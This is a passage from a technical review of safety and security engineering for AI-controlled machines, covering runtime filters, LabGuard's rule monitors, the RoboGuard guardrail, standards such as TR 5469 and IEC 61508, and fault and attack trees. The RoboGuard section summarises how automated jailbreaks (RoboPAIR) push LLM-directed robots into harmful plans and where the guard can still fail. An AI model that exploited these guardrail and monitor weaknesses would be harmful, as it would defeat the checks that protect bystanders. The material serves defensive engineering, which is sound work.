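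The definition of the forbidden region mattered much less. One rule rejected commands that brought the object near both terminals, which matches the physical hazard. Another rejected commands that brought it near either terminal. With a 5 mm margin, the both-terminals rule left hazards in 31 per cent of episodes and the either-terminal rule in 8 per cent. But when the margin was 20 mm for the both-terminals rule and 10 mm for the either-terminal rule, hazards remained in 1.6 per cent of episodes under each, and the controller completed about the same number of tasks. An object that approaches both terminals has to approach one of them first, so the either-terminal rule also prevents the hazard if its margin is large enough.

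A conventional collision monitor would have been little use. In a related test, two-thirds of the hazardous episodes involved no contact with any object. A contact monitor intervened on 9.7 per cent of actions without changing the hazard rate. It also turned 17 successful episodes into failures and only two failures into successes.

So engineers can define this hazard using two distances, and a simple calculation detects it. Measuring those distances is harder. The simulator supplied them exactly, but when the researchers gave the filter wrong distances, hazards rose from 1.6 per cent to 9.4 per cent for typical errors of 20 mm in each terminal's position. An error of only 10 mm in the carried object's dimensions raised them to 12 per cent. If the object is larger than the dimensions given to the filter, it is closer to both terminals than the filter calculates, whereas separate errors in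 the terminals' positions may partly cancel. A real recycling plant handles many kinds of objects, so it would probably need a camera and a network to estimate their size.

The 27 per cent rate without a filter is not an estimate of how often this happens in a plant, because the researchers deliberately put the terminals in the way. With the terminals at bench height, the arm carried its load safely over them. Moving the battery out of the route may therefore be more effective than any filter. Discharging the cells first or covering one terminal with an insulating cap may be too. IEC 61508 gives inherently safe design priority over protective devices for the same reason.

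### LabGuard turns written rules into monitors

Laboratories already have written rules about dangerous mixtures, which may help with hazards that are hard to specify. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such rules into a form that software can check. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a record of the two substances, the actions covered (pour, transfer and mix), the condition to check and the response, which is to block the action. A conventional program turns the record into a runtime monitor. The translation happens in advance, so no language model runs while the robot is moving.

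The monitor checks each proposed action against a list of containers and their contents, volumes and temperatures. This list is always right in simulation, but in a real laboratory someone might top up a beaker without recording it, and the monitor would then approve a pour that makes the beaker overflow.

Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios, using rules from different sources.

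| Source of the monitors' rules | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios wrongly flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Text-pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's translation | 41 | 7 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 | 4 |

Even with perfect translation, LabGuard missed 16 unsafe scenarios because it had no type of monitor for them, for example for reactions that release heat. Errors in the language model's automatic translation caused the other 13 misses. A better model alone would therefore leave almost a quarter of the unsafe scenarios undetected. The paper also credits a version without any safety layer with 7 catches, so the monitors' contribution is smaller than it appears in the table.

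False alarms are a problem too. If LabGuard flagged 7 of every 30 safe procedures in practice, chemists would soon try to turn it off. The rate was much lower in the simulated robot tasks, with interventions on less than 0.5 per cent of steps.

In the main result, unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent when monitors were built with LabGuard's full translation method instead of an untrained language model's translations. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the result shows that better translation makes better monitors. It does not measure how much safer the robot is than it would be with no monitor.

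The violation counts also depend on what did the counting. In the main robot tests, LabGuard's own safety layer logged between 0.2 and 0.6 violations per episode. It could log only violations that its rules covered, and there was no comparable count for the robot without the layer. In a separate test with a difficult pouring task, the researchers replayed the recordings through a checker and reported a fall from 2.8 to 0.6 violations per episode. The paper calls this checker independent of the safety layer, but its appendix describes it as the same kind of compiled monitor that LabGuard uses. If a rule is missing or wrong, neither the safety layer nor the checker will detect the resulting accident.

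Two other results from the pouring task are more persuasive. Collisions fell from 1.9 to 0.5 per episode, and counting them doesn't depend on how someone translated a chemical rule. The robot also finished the task in 40 per cent of episodes instead of 10, although each version ran for only 30 episodes, so this is roughly 12 successes instead of 3. The most effective single module was a filter on joint positions and speeds, which cut violations to 0.9 on its own. This supports the reply in part, since conventional limits on measured quantities produced much of the reduction even in a system designed to account for chemistry.

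### RoboGuard and robots that take verbal orders

A user can also give a dangerous order, such as blocking a fire exit, to a robot directed by a language model. The model will usually refuse, but a carefully worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can get around the refusal. Authentication doesn't prevent this because the user may be authorized to give the robot orders.

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested on a wheeled robot, checks the plan instead of the prompt. It works in four steps:

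1. The designer writes general rules, such as a rule against harming people.
2. A second language model receives these rules, a description of what the robot can do and the robot's current map. It never receives the user's prompt.
3. This model turns the rules into precise constraints for the present surroundings, for example that the robot must not drive to the place where a person is standing.
4. A conventional program checks the plan against the constraints and rejects the plan if it breaks any of them.

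Keeping the prompt away from the second model is a good idea, because a jailbreak then has to get past that model's constraints without any direct input to it. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the output of step 4 always satisfies the constraints, but the proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are right. If the second model doesn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon, the program will approve a plan to fetch one for an attack, because the plan satisfies the constraints.

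The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, such as knocking a shelf onto a bystander, and tried each in three simulated settings. Without RoboGuard, the robot's planner complied with 1.3 per cent of the plain requests. With prompts from RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, it complied with 92.3 per cent. The attack made dangerous plans about 70 times as common, and an attacker would want the same effect on the chlorine calculation.

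RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The rate was 5.2 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of RoboGuard's internal state. On the real robot, every jailbreak worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it, but that test used only 35 harmful requests, so the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8 per cent with RoboGuard.

A miss rate of 2.3 per cent is within the numerical limit for SIL 1, which requires a function that rarely has to act to fail on fewer than 1 demand in 10. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 2.3 per cent chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. RoboGuard would need to limit repeated attempts, or raise an alarm after the first few, before such a miss rate meant much.

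RoboGuard apparently had no effect on safe tasks, since the robot completed all of them with and without it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were only ten kinds of safe task and they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. Even if those ten were a random sample of the safe tasks the robot might do, RoboGuard could still block up to a quarter of such tasks, and the ten were probably easier than a random sample. Delivering a hammer to a carpenter would be a much better test, because a constraint strict enough to stop an attack might also stop the delivery.

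RoboGuard also has two common-cause weaknesses. In the experiments, the planner and the guard both used GPT-4o, so a hazard that GPT-4o fails to identify could get past both. Designers can avoid this by choosing a different model for the guard. Both models also rely on the same map, which is harder to duplicate, and the researchers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. If a person isn't on the map yet, no constraint protects them.

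Rejecting an unsafe plan isn't always enough. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely, but if it is standing in a fire exit, stopping there blocks the exit, which is the harm the rule was meant to prevent. RoboGuard would have to produce a constraint that sends the robot elsewhere. RoboGuard also checks plans by which room to enter or which object to approach, so the robot still needs a conventional system to limit its speed and stop it when someone steps in front of it.

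### How the safety standards classify AI

TR 5469 helps engineers assess which parts of such a system need safety integrity. One of its two classification scales is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. In the table, the examples for A2 and C come from the technical report, and the others apply its definitions to the systems discussed here.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
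|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automatic decisions possible | RoboGuard's second language model |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network that only diagnoses faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | LabGuard's rule translator |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that drafts warnings for an operator |
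| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI that changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network behind the heater's cut-off |

The other scale concerns the technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II, they must supplement those standards with additional methods. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. According to the technical report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them may belong to class I.

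The existing standards are enough for all three classes at level D, but TR 5469 has no solution for class III at any other level. A large language model is therefore acceptable as an untrusted controller if a conventional safety function fully contains it, but it has no recognised route to approval as the guard. This amounts to official support for the reply. The reply fails, however, when only a network can detect the hazard, and that network then moves from level D to level A1.

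TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors as ways to reach level D, but the definition requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation. A fully isolated controller can still make the safety function act more often, which is the example given for level C. Even the heater belongs in D only if its cut-off can cope with a network that triggers it constantly. A relay that lasts 100,000 operations will reach that number in about ten weeks if the network triggers it every minute.

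The third edition of IEC 61508 builds on these classes. Its published draft scope covers class I software, covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, and doesn't cover class III. Engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs class III software, so a "SIL 2" label on a robot's computer may not apply to the neural network running on it.

TS 22440 turns the subject of TR 5469 into a three-part technical specification. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, part 1 contains the requirements, and the German project for it began in February 2025. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body, describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*,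 so at least that part was still a draft that spring. If part 1 comes out later than the new IEC 61508, that standard will nominally cover class II software but refer engineers to requirements that have not yet been published.

According to BSI, the specification will also include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. A guard such as RoboGuard needs more than this, because its main purpose is to resist people who are trying to defeat it.

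### Government guidance for industrial operators

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries published non-binding guidance for plant operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It recommends that operators understand the risks of AI, consider whether a plant needs it, decide who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and a way to fail safely. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

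Human oversight of a model fits the usage levels well because it keeps the model out of level A1. Oversight is most practical where AI advises a person, who can compare the advice with ordinary instruments before opening a valve. A person could also approve a RoboGuard robot's plan to visit a room. But nobody can individually approve the 400 commands a drone controller sends each second, so oversight of fast equipment has to come from a conventional safety function.

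People can also make things worse when they do have time to intervene. TR 5469 gives the example of an automated car that slows down on black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

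## How can safety and security layers be verified together?

A safety engineer can show that an emergency stop works, and a security engineer can show that a firewall keeps intruders out, without either noticing that the firewall blocks the emergency stop. Engineers can find such effects only by analysing, formally verifying or testing the two layers as one system.

### Four relations between safety and security

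Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, list four relations between safety and security requirements: dependence, reinforcement, conflict and independence. They credit the list to Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou (2010), in *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)*.

Dependence means that one requirement holds only if the other does. The attack on the Saudi plant showed that a shutdown system depends on security in this way. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) describes another route for such an attack: in many plants, the control and safety systems share sensor readings over a data link. If faults alone would cause an accident once in 10,000 years, and an intruder uses the link to defeat both systems once in 500 years, an accident happens about once in 476 years.

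Reinforcement means that a safety measure also serves security, or the reverse. Engineers often add a checksum to a message so that the receiver can detect accidental corruption. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, point out that an authentication code detects such corruption too, which makes the checksum superfluous. A checksum can't replace an authentication code, because an intruder can compute a valid checksum for a forged message. Removing the checksum to save space turns reinforcement into dependence, because nothing then detects a corrupted message if a technician switches authentication off for maintenance.

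Li and Hankin illustrate conflict with an imagined pipeline in which one field controller runs a pump and another runs a valve. When a sensor detects abnormal pressure, the pump has to stop and the valve has to close. Normally the first controller reports the alarm to a control centre, which sends the commands. If an attacker jams the connection to the centre, the first controller stops the pump itself and sends the second controller a direct command to close the valve. But a security patch on the connection between the two controllers accidentally blocks that command, so the valve stays open.

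Li and Hankin's program scores each situation by counting the desirable conditions it meets and subtracting the undesirable ones. When the connection to the centre is jammed, the patch raises the security score from −3 to −2 but lowers the safety score from 1 to 0, so the program reports a conflict. It can detect this conflict only because they wrote a rule that the patch may block the connection, and it can't discover side effects that nobody has listed.

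*Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) gives an example of independence in its analysis of a car's headlamps. In this design, a monitor shuts down the camera that detects oncoming cars if the camera is faulty. No network path leads from the car's outside connections to the monitor, so adding it gives a remote intruder nothing new to attack.

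The relation between two measures can change with the circumstances. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) found in its case study that the same events interacted in very different ways. For example, the pipeline patch does no visible harm as long as the control centre can still close the valve.

### How often may a guardrail be wrong?

A guardrail that conflicts with a safety function may still be worth having if it rarely blocks a genuine command. Suppose a shutdown function fails on 0.001 of demands because of faults, and an attacker disables it on another 0.001, for a total of 0.002. A guardrail stops 90 per cent of the attacks, which leaves 0.0001, but wrongly blocks a fraction b of demands. The total is now

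0.001 + 0.0001 + b = 0.0011 + b

The total is less than 0.002 only if b is below 0.0009. With b = 0.0005, the total falls to 0.0016, so the guardrail helps. With b = 0.002, it rises to 0.0031, and the function fails over 50 per cent more often than without the guardrail, even though the guardrail still stops nine attacks in ten.

For functions that rarely act, SIL 2 covers failure on 0.001 to 0.01 of demands. The function is in that range without a guardrail and with either of these two guardrails, so the difference would not change its SIL.

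Nigam and colleagues object to calculations of this kind because the probabilities of attacks are of a different order of magnitude from the fault probabilities safety engineers work with, so combining them in one figure no longer makes sense. A hardware fault rate stays much the same from year to year, whereas the attack rate could be close to zero until someone publishes an exploit and then rise a hundredfold in a week. This is also why some engineers prefer to assume that security is effective when they assess safety.

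The comparison is still useful if the attack probability p is given as a range. The guardrail helps if b is less than 0.9p. The table gives the total failure probability for three values of p in an assumed range of 0.0001 to 0.01.

| Attack probability p | No guardrail | b = 0.0005 | b = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 0.0030 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 |
| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 |

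The first guardrail helps if attackers disable the function on more than about 1 demand in 1,800, and the second only if they do so on more than about 1 in 450. If both stop the same share of attacks, the one with the lower b is better at every p, so choosing between them doesn't require knowing p exactly. For every p in the range, a guardrail helps if its b is below 0.00009 and does harm if its b is above 0.009.

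Assuming the worst about attacks, by setting p to 1, doesn't solve the problem either, because the calculation would then justify a guardrail that wrongly blocks almost 90 per cent of genuine demands.

The 90 per cent figure is also uncertain, because attackers who learn how the guardrail works will try to get around it. If the guardrail stops only half the attacks, the limit on b at p = 0.001 falls from 0.0009 to 0.0005. An attacker may also be able to raise b, for example by sending bad messages in a genuine sensor's name until the guardrail locks that sensor out. Engineers can measure b in tests, but it will stay at the measured rate only if attackers can't trigger wrong blocks.

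Nigam and colleagues also describe a measure from other researchers that needs no attack rate. Engineers count the known reasons why a safety argument might be wrong and how many of those they have ruled out, which is 25 of 60 in the example given. This measure gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. Li and Hankin's scores have the same weakness because they count every condition equally.

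### Finding dangerous commands with STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec is a method for finding dangerous commands and feedback without estimating how likely they are. It comes from STAMP, a theory that attributes accidents to inadequate control instead of broken parts. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) surveys STPA-Sec and 13 other approaches that model safety and security together. STPA-Sec and a related method, STPA-SafeSec, examine what happens when a command or feedback message is wrong, for example because it comes too early, in the wrong order or from an intruder.

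Kolb and colleagues give the example of a door that must let people out in a fire and keep burglars out. If someone turns the lock while the door is open, the door can't close and anyone can walk in. Neither the door nor the lock is broken, so a list of component failures would miss this problem.

An engineer applying the method to the braking car from the earlier examples would start with the brake command, which could be missing, come too late, end too soon or come when the car should keep moving. The engineer would then look for causes in each part of the control loop, including the guardrail. A filter that holds the command for 0.2 s would be listed as a cause of late braking, and a false intervention on a motorway as a cause of braking when the car should keep moving. The method would also identify the laboratory robot's pouring of acid into bleach as a hazard, even though every part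 works.

STPA-Sec doesn't give a failure probability, so it can't show whether b is small enough. Kolb and colleagues describe it as a manual process that depends on experts who know the system. An expert who doesn't know that a virus scan can delay the brake command will not list that delay. Kolb and colleagues also note that STPA-Sec can reveal conflicts between safety and security but doesn't provide a way to record them in a model.

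### Trees that combine faults and attacks

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. An attack tree uses the same structure for the steps of an attack. From either tree, engineers can calculate the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that lead to the accident.

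Take the pipeline and let the accident be that the valve stays open when the pressure is abnormal. There are two routes for the command to close it, and both have to fail. The route through the control centre fails if an attacker jams either of its two connections. The direct route fails if an attacker jams it or a patch blocks it. This gives four minimal cut sets:

- the first centre connection jammed and the direct one jammed
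- the first centre connection jammed and the direct one blocked by the patch
- the second centre connection jammed and the direct one jammed
- the second centre connection jammed and the direct one blocked by the patch

Two of the four combinations that lead to an accident involve both an attack and a maintenance mistake. A security engineer who considered only attacks would miss these two, and a safety engineer who considered only mistakes would miss all four.

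Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently, so engineers have to take care when they join the two. Suppose two events under an OR gate have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005. In a fault tree, either event may happen by chance, so the combined probability is just under 0.0015. In an attack tree, as Kolb and colleagues explain, the result is usually the larger value, 0.001, because analysts assume the attacker will choose the best route.

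Trees also assume that their lowest-level events are statistically independent, so an engineer has to draw a common cause, such as the failure of a power supply shared by a filter and a fallback, as one event that affects both.

Conflict is harder to represent in a tree than the other relations. In an ordinary tree, each additional failure can only make the outcome worse. However, a locked door that protects against burglary is dangerous in a fire, and blocking a message does harm unless the message is forged, in which case it helps. The tree therefore needs a NOT gate or an equivalent. Kolb and colleagues found that only five of the 14 approaches in the survey could fully express all four relations.

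Two of these are particularly useful for control systems. Attack-fault trees can represent the order of events and an attacker's skills and resources. Engineers can use them to calculate, for instance, how likely an attack is to succeed on a given budget. Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes (BDMPs) give each event several modes, such as idle, active and successful, and let one event start another. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses them to rank the risks to a pipeline from both accidents and malice and, in a simpler case, to choose between conflicting requirements.

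### Automated reasoning about a car's headlamps

Dantas and Nigam wrote a program called SafSecPat that automates part of this work. The engineer describes the system's parts, connections, faults and hazards as logical statements. The program then searches for design patterns that address the faults and hazards. These patterns are standard solutions such as a watchdog or a firewall.

Their example comes from ISO 21434, the car industry's security standard. A body control unit passes the driver's commands to the headlamps, and a camera helps to switch between high and low beam. The more serious hazard is that the lights go out during night driving. SafSecPat worked through the design as follows:

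1. For the body control unit, it recommended two pairs of computers. If the first pair's outputs disagree, the second pair takes over, and if those disagree too, the system goes to a safe state. For the camera it recommended the monitor mentioned earlier.
2. It treated every failure as something an attacker might try to cause, then searched for paths from the car's diagnostic port, mobile connection and Bluetooth. It found six threats, three against the control unit and three against the network that carries its commands.
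3. It recommended one firewall, placed where all six paths enter that network.
4. It listed side effects. The firewall might wrongly block messages, and the parts that compare the paired computers' outputs were a new target within an intruder's reach. The same firewall could, in principle, protect them.

The second step is valuable because a fault that rarely happens by accident can still be easy to cause on purpose. Dantas and Nigam had left the network's failure out of their safety goals because they considered it too unlikely, but an intruder with access can cause it by flooding the network with messages.

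They conclude that the firewall's new fault might do no harm, because the headlamps don't need messages from outside the car, though the firewall could still block a software update sent by Bluetooth. If the firewall were between the body control unit and the headlamps instead, the same fault could leave the driver without headlamps.

People still have to weigh the side effects against each other. If they decide the firewall's fault matters, SafSecPat can recommend a second firewall from a different development team and a detector that compares the two. These additions have their own side effects, so people have to review the design again. Dantas and Nigam leave finding the best compromise to future work.

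SafSecPat models only two types of failure, a wrong output and a missing one, so it can't represent a firewall that delivers a correct brake command 0.2 s late. Its attacker model also ignores encryption, so it reports some attacks that wouldn't work. In a separate industrial case with eight faults, SafSecPat took about ten minutes to compute all solutions. That is acceptable during design, but Dantas and Nigam expect the time to grow with the number of faults and haven't yet studied how fast.

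### What the 2021 survey found missing

Kolb and colleagues found that half of the 14 approaches they surveyed joined fault trees to attack trees, and that none added a new construct for the interactions between safety and security. An engineer can put a firewall and an emergency stop in the same model, but has to model the conflict between them with general-purpose constructs. The survey also found no new measures of these interactions and no large case studies, and the largest tree it lists has 24 gates.

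The survey also states that nobody had studied trade-offs between safety and security. This is slightly too strong, because the survey credits one approach with doing so. That approach combines attack trees with diagrams of an accident's causes and consequences.

Later work has filled part of these gaps. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) presents a fast way to calculate trade-offs while keeping safety and security measures separate. The method produces a set of options in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. This suits the break-even problem because an engineer can compare wrong blocks with successful attacks without first adding them together.

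*Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) lets engineers query a joint model and applies this to a water network. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds defence mechanisms, with case studies on a smart electricity grid and in aerospace. Engineers can ask, for example, which minimal cut sets remain if a certain part has already failed. In the pipeline example, if the patch has already blocked the direct connection, jamming either connection to the control centre is enough to keep the valve open.

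*Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies such trees to spacecraft, and *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents software tools for joint modelling. More case studies exist now than in 2021, but better tools can't provide a reliable attack rate or reveal a side effect that is missing from the model.

The 2021 survey covers conventional systems, such as pipelines, a cruise control and, for STPA-SafeSec, a microgrid. SafSecPat's library includes the Simplex architecture, but its headlamp example uses neither that architecture nor a learned controller. The methods can still handle a learned controller if engineers don't try to estimate how often it goes wrong. In a tree, they can give the event "the controller commands something dangerous" a probability of 1. If an accident requires both a dangerous command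 and a failed filter, its probability then equals the probability that the filter fails. The tree also shows that the filter is now a single point of failure.

### NASA's proof of the switching architecture

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA took the same approach to learned controllers in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify the Simplex architecture for drones. They treated the learned controller as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

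The monitor looks at the drone at least once every τ seconds and gives control to the fallback if its switching condition no longer holds. The general proof reduces the safety of the whole system to three smaller claims:

1. At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback could safely take over.
2. While the learned controller is in charge, the system stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the fallback can safely take over.
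3. Once it has taken over, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

If the fallback is to return control, a fourth claim is that the monitor's condition holds again before it does so. Engineers have to prove these claims for each new design, but they only have to prove once that the claims are sufficient.

One of the three examples is a delivery drone that meets another drone head-on between tall buildings. The fallback moves it sideways with acceleration A until the two are a distance D apart, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. Since they approach each other at up to twice the maximum speed V, the learned controller may stay in charge only while the gap is larger than

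D + 2V · (τ + √(2D/A))

With D = 10 m, A = 5 m/s², V = 15 m/s and τ = 0.1 s, this is 10 + 30 × 2.1 = 73 m. Every extra 0.1 s between checks adds 3 m.

The proof doesn't model attacks or security software, but its formula can be used to calculate the effect of a delay. Suppose the gap is just over 73 m at one check and a security scan delays the next by 0.5 s. The fallback then starts 0.6 s after the first check instead of 0.1 s, and the drones come within about 6.5 m of each other (the larger of their forward and sideways distances), which is less than the 10 m limit. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that checks are at most τ apart. A security engineer who knows τ can test whether a scan breaks that assumption without understanding the rest of the proof.

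The proof also relies on accurate positions, a working fallback and a limit on the network's speed. Engineers should enforce that limit in the trusted part of the system, because an attacker can bypass a limit set in the network's own software, as on the rover.

In another example, one drone follows another. Work on the proof revealed that τ must be no longer than the time the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. However, the paper's formula for the switching distance appears to contain a mistake. If the follower can be 10 m/s faster than the leader, brakes at 5 m/s² and has τ = 0.5 s, the printed formula gives 9.4 m on top of the minimum separation. A hand calculation gives 15 m, with 5 m covered before the monitor reacts and 10 m during braking. The computer-checked files, which NASA has published, may contain the correct version. An engineer should take the condition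 from those files, because the theorem prover did not check the printed formula.

The examples are mathematical models, and none has a neural network as its controller. They show that the switching rule can contain any controller that meets the assumptions. Tests must then establish whether a real drone meets those assumptions.

### Testing faults, attacks and guardrail failures together

For the pipeline, one test could jam the connection to the control centre and another could install the patch. The valve closes in both tests, so the system passes, and only a test that combines the jamming and the patch reveals the accident.

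A combined test of the braking car might hide an obstacle from the camera with glare, flood the network with forged messages and freeze the safety filter in the same run. The car passes only if its brakes act in time, whether or not an alarm sounds. Testers also have to vary when each event begins, as the 3 ms scan example showed, and use a simulator or a duplicate system instead of live equipment.

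The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of events tested. Ten faults, ten attacks and ten guardrail failures make 30 single tests, 300 pairs of events of different kinds and 1,000 combinations of all three kinds. At one minute per run, these 1,330 tests take about 22 hours. With 50 events of each kind, the combinations of all three number 125,000 and take nearly three months.

Engineers can use the minimal cut sets to decide what to test first. Nigam and colleagues similarly suggest that penetration testers look up single points of failure in the safety analysis and attack those. But testers also need to try some random combinations, because the cut sets include only events that someone thought of.

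Measuring b needs a different test, with many genuine demands and no attack. To be 95 per cent confident that b is below 0.0009, engineers need about 3,300 demands without a single wrong block. A guardrail with a true rate of 0.0005 would fail that test about four times in five, even though its rate is below the limit. With 20,000 demands, engineers could accept up to ten wrong blocks and reach the same confidence. A plant may need its shutdown function only once a year, so engineers have to create nearly all of these demands artificially, and they should include rare conditions such as a restart or an expired certificate.

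The microgrid and rover experiments described earlier cover part of such a programme for learned controllers. Both tested a working guardrail against an attack on the controller, so they don't show what would happen if the guardrail failed during an attack.

### After a security patch or a new model

A test result applies only to the versions that engineers tested. Repeating every test after each change is safest but may be too slow if developers retrain a network every week. Engineers can repeat fewer tests if they know which assumptions each result depends on. The table gives examples for a robot with a learned controller, a safety filter and a fallback.

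| Change | What may remain valid | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | The proof of how the fallback moves the robot | Message paths, delays, restarts and the rate of wrong blocks |
| New firewall rule | Tests of the filter on its own | Every message that the safety function needs, including rare ones |
| Retrained network | A proof that treats the network as a black box | Processor time, speed limits, interventions and deadlocks |
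| New fallback | Measurements of the network's computing time | The recoverable region, the switching rule and the combined tests |

The effects of changing the network (third row) are easy to underestimate. A retrained network may perform better on its own but output more commands near the filter's limit, so the filter intervenes more often. A larger network may use so much memory bandwidth that the monitor misses its deadline. This can break the safety proof's assumption about τ, although neither change affects the proof's logic.

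Engineers can use Li and Hankin's comparison of scores before and after a change as a quick first check of a patch. They would have to run it both in normal operation and with the connection to the control centre jammed, because the conflict appears only when the connection is jammed.

While the tests run, the weakness that a patch is meant to fix stays open. If each of the 20,000 demands takes 10 s, the tests take about 56 hours on one simulator and 7 hours on eight. For an urgent patch, an engineer could run the most dangerous combinations first, install the patch on one robot and keep the old version ready on the others.

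Some assumptions are also easy to check after installation. The drone's monitor, for example, can record the time between its checks. If a patch makes the longest interval exceed τ, engineers can see this in the records and ground the drone, perhaps before it meets another drone between the buildings.
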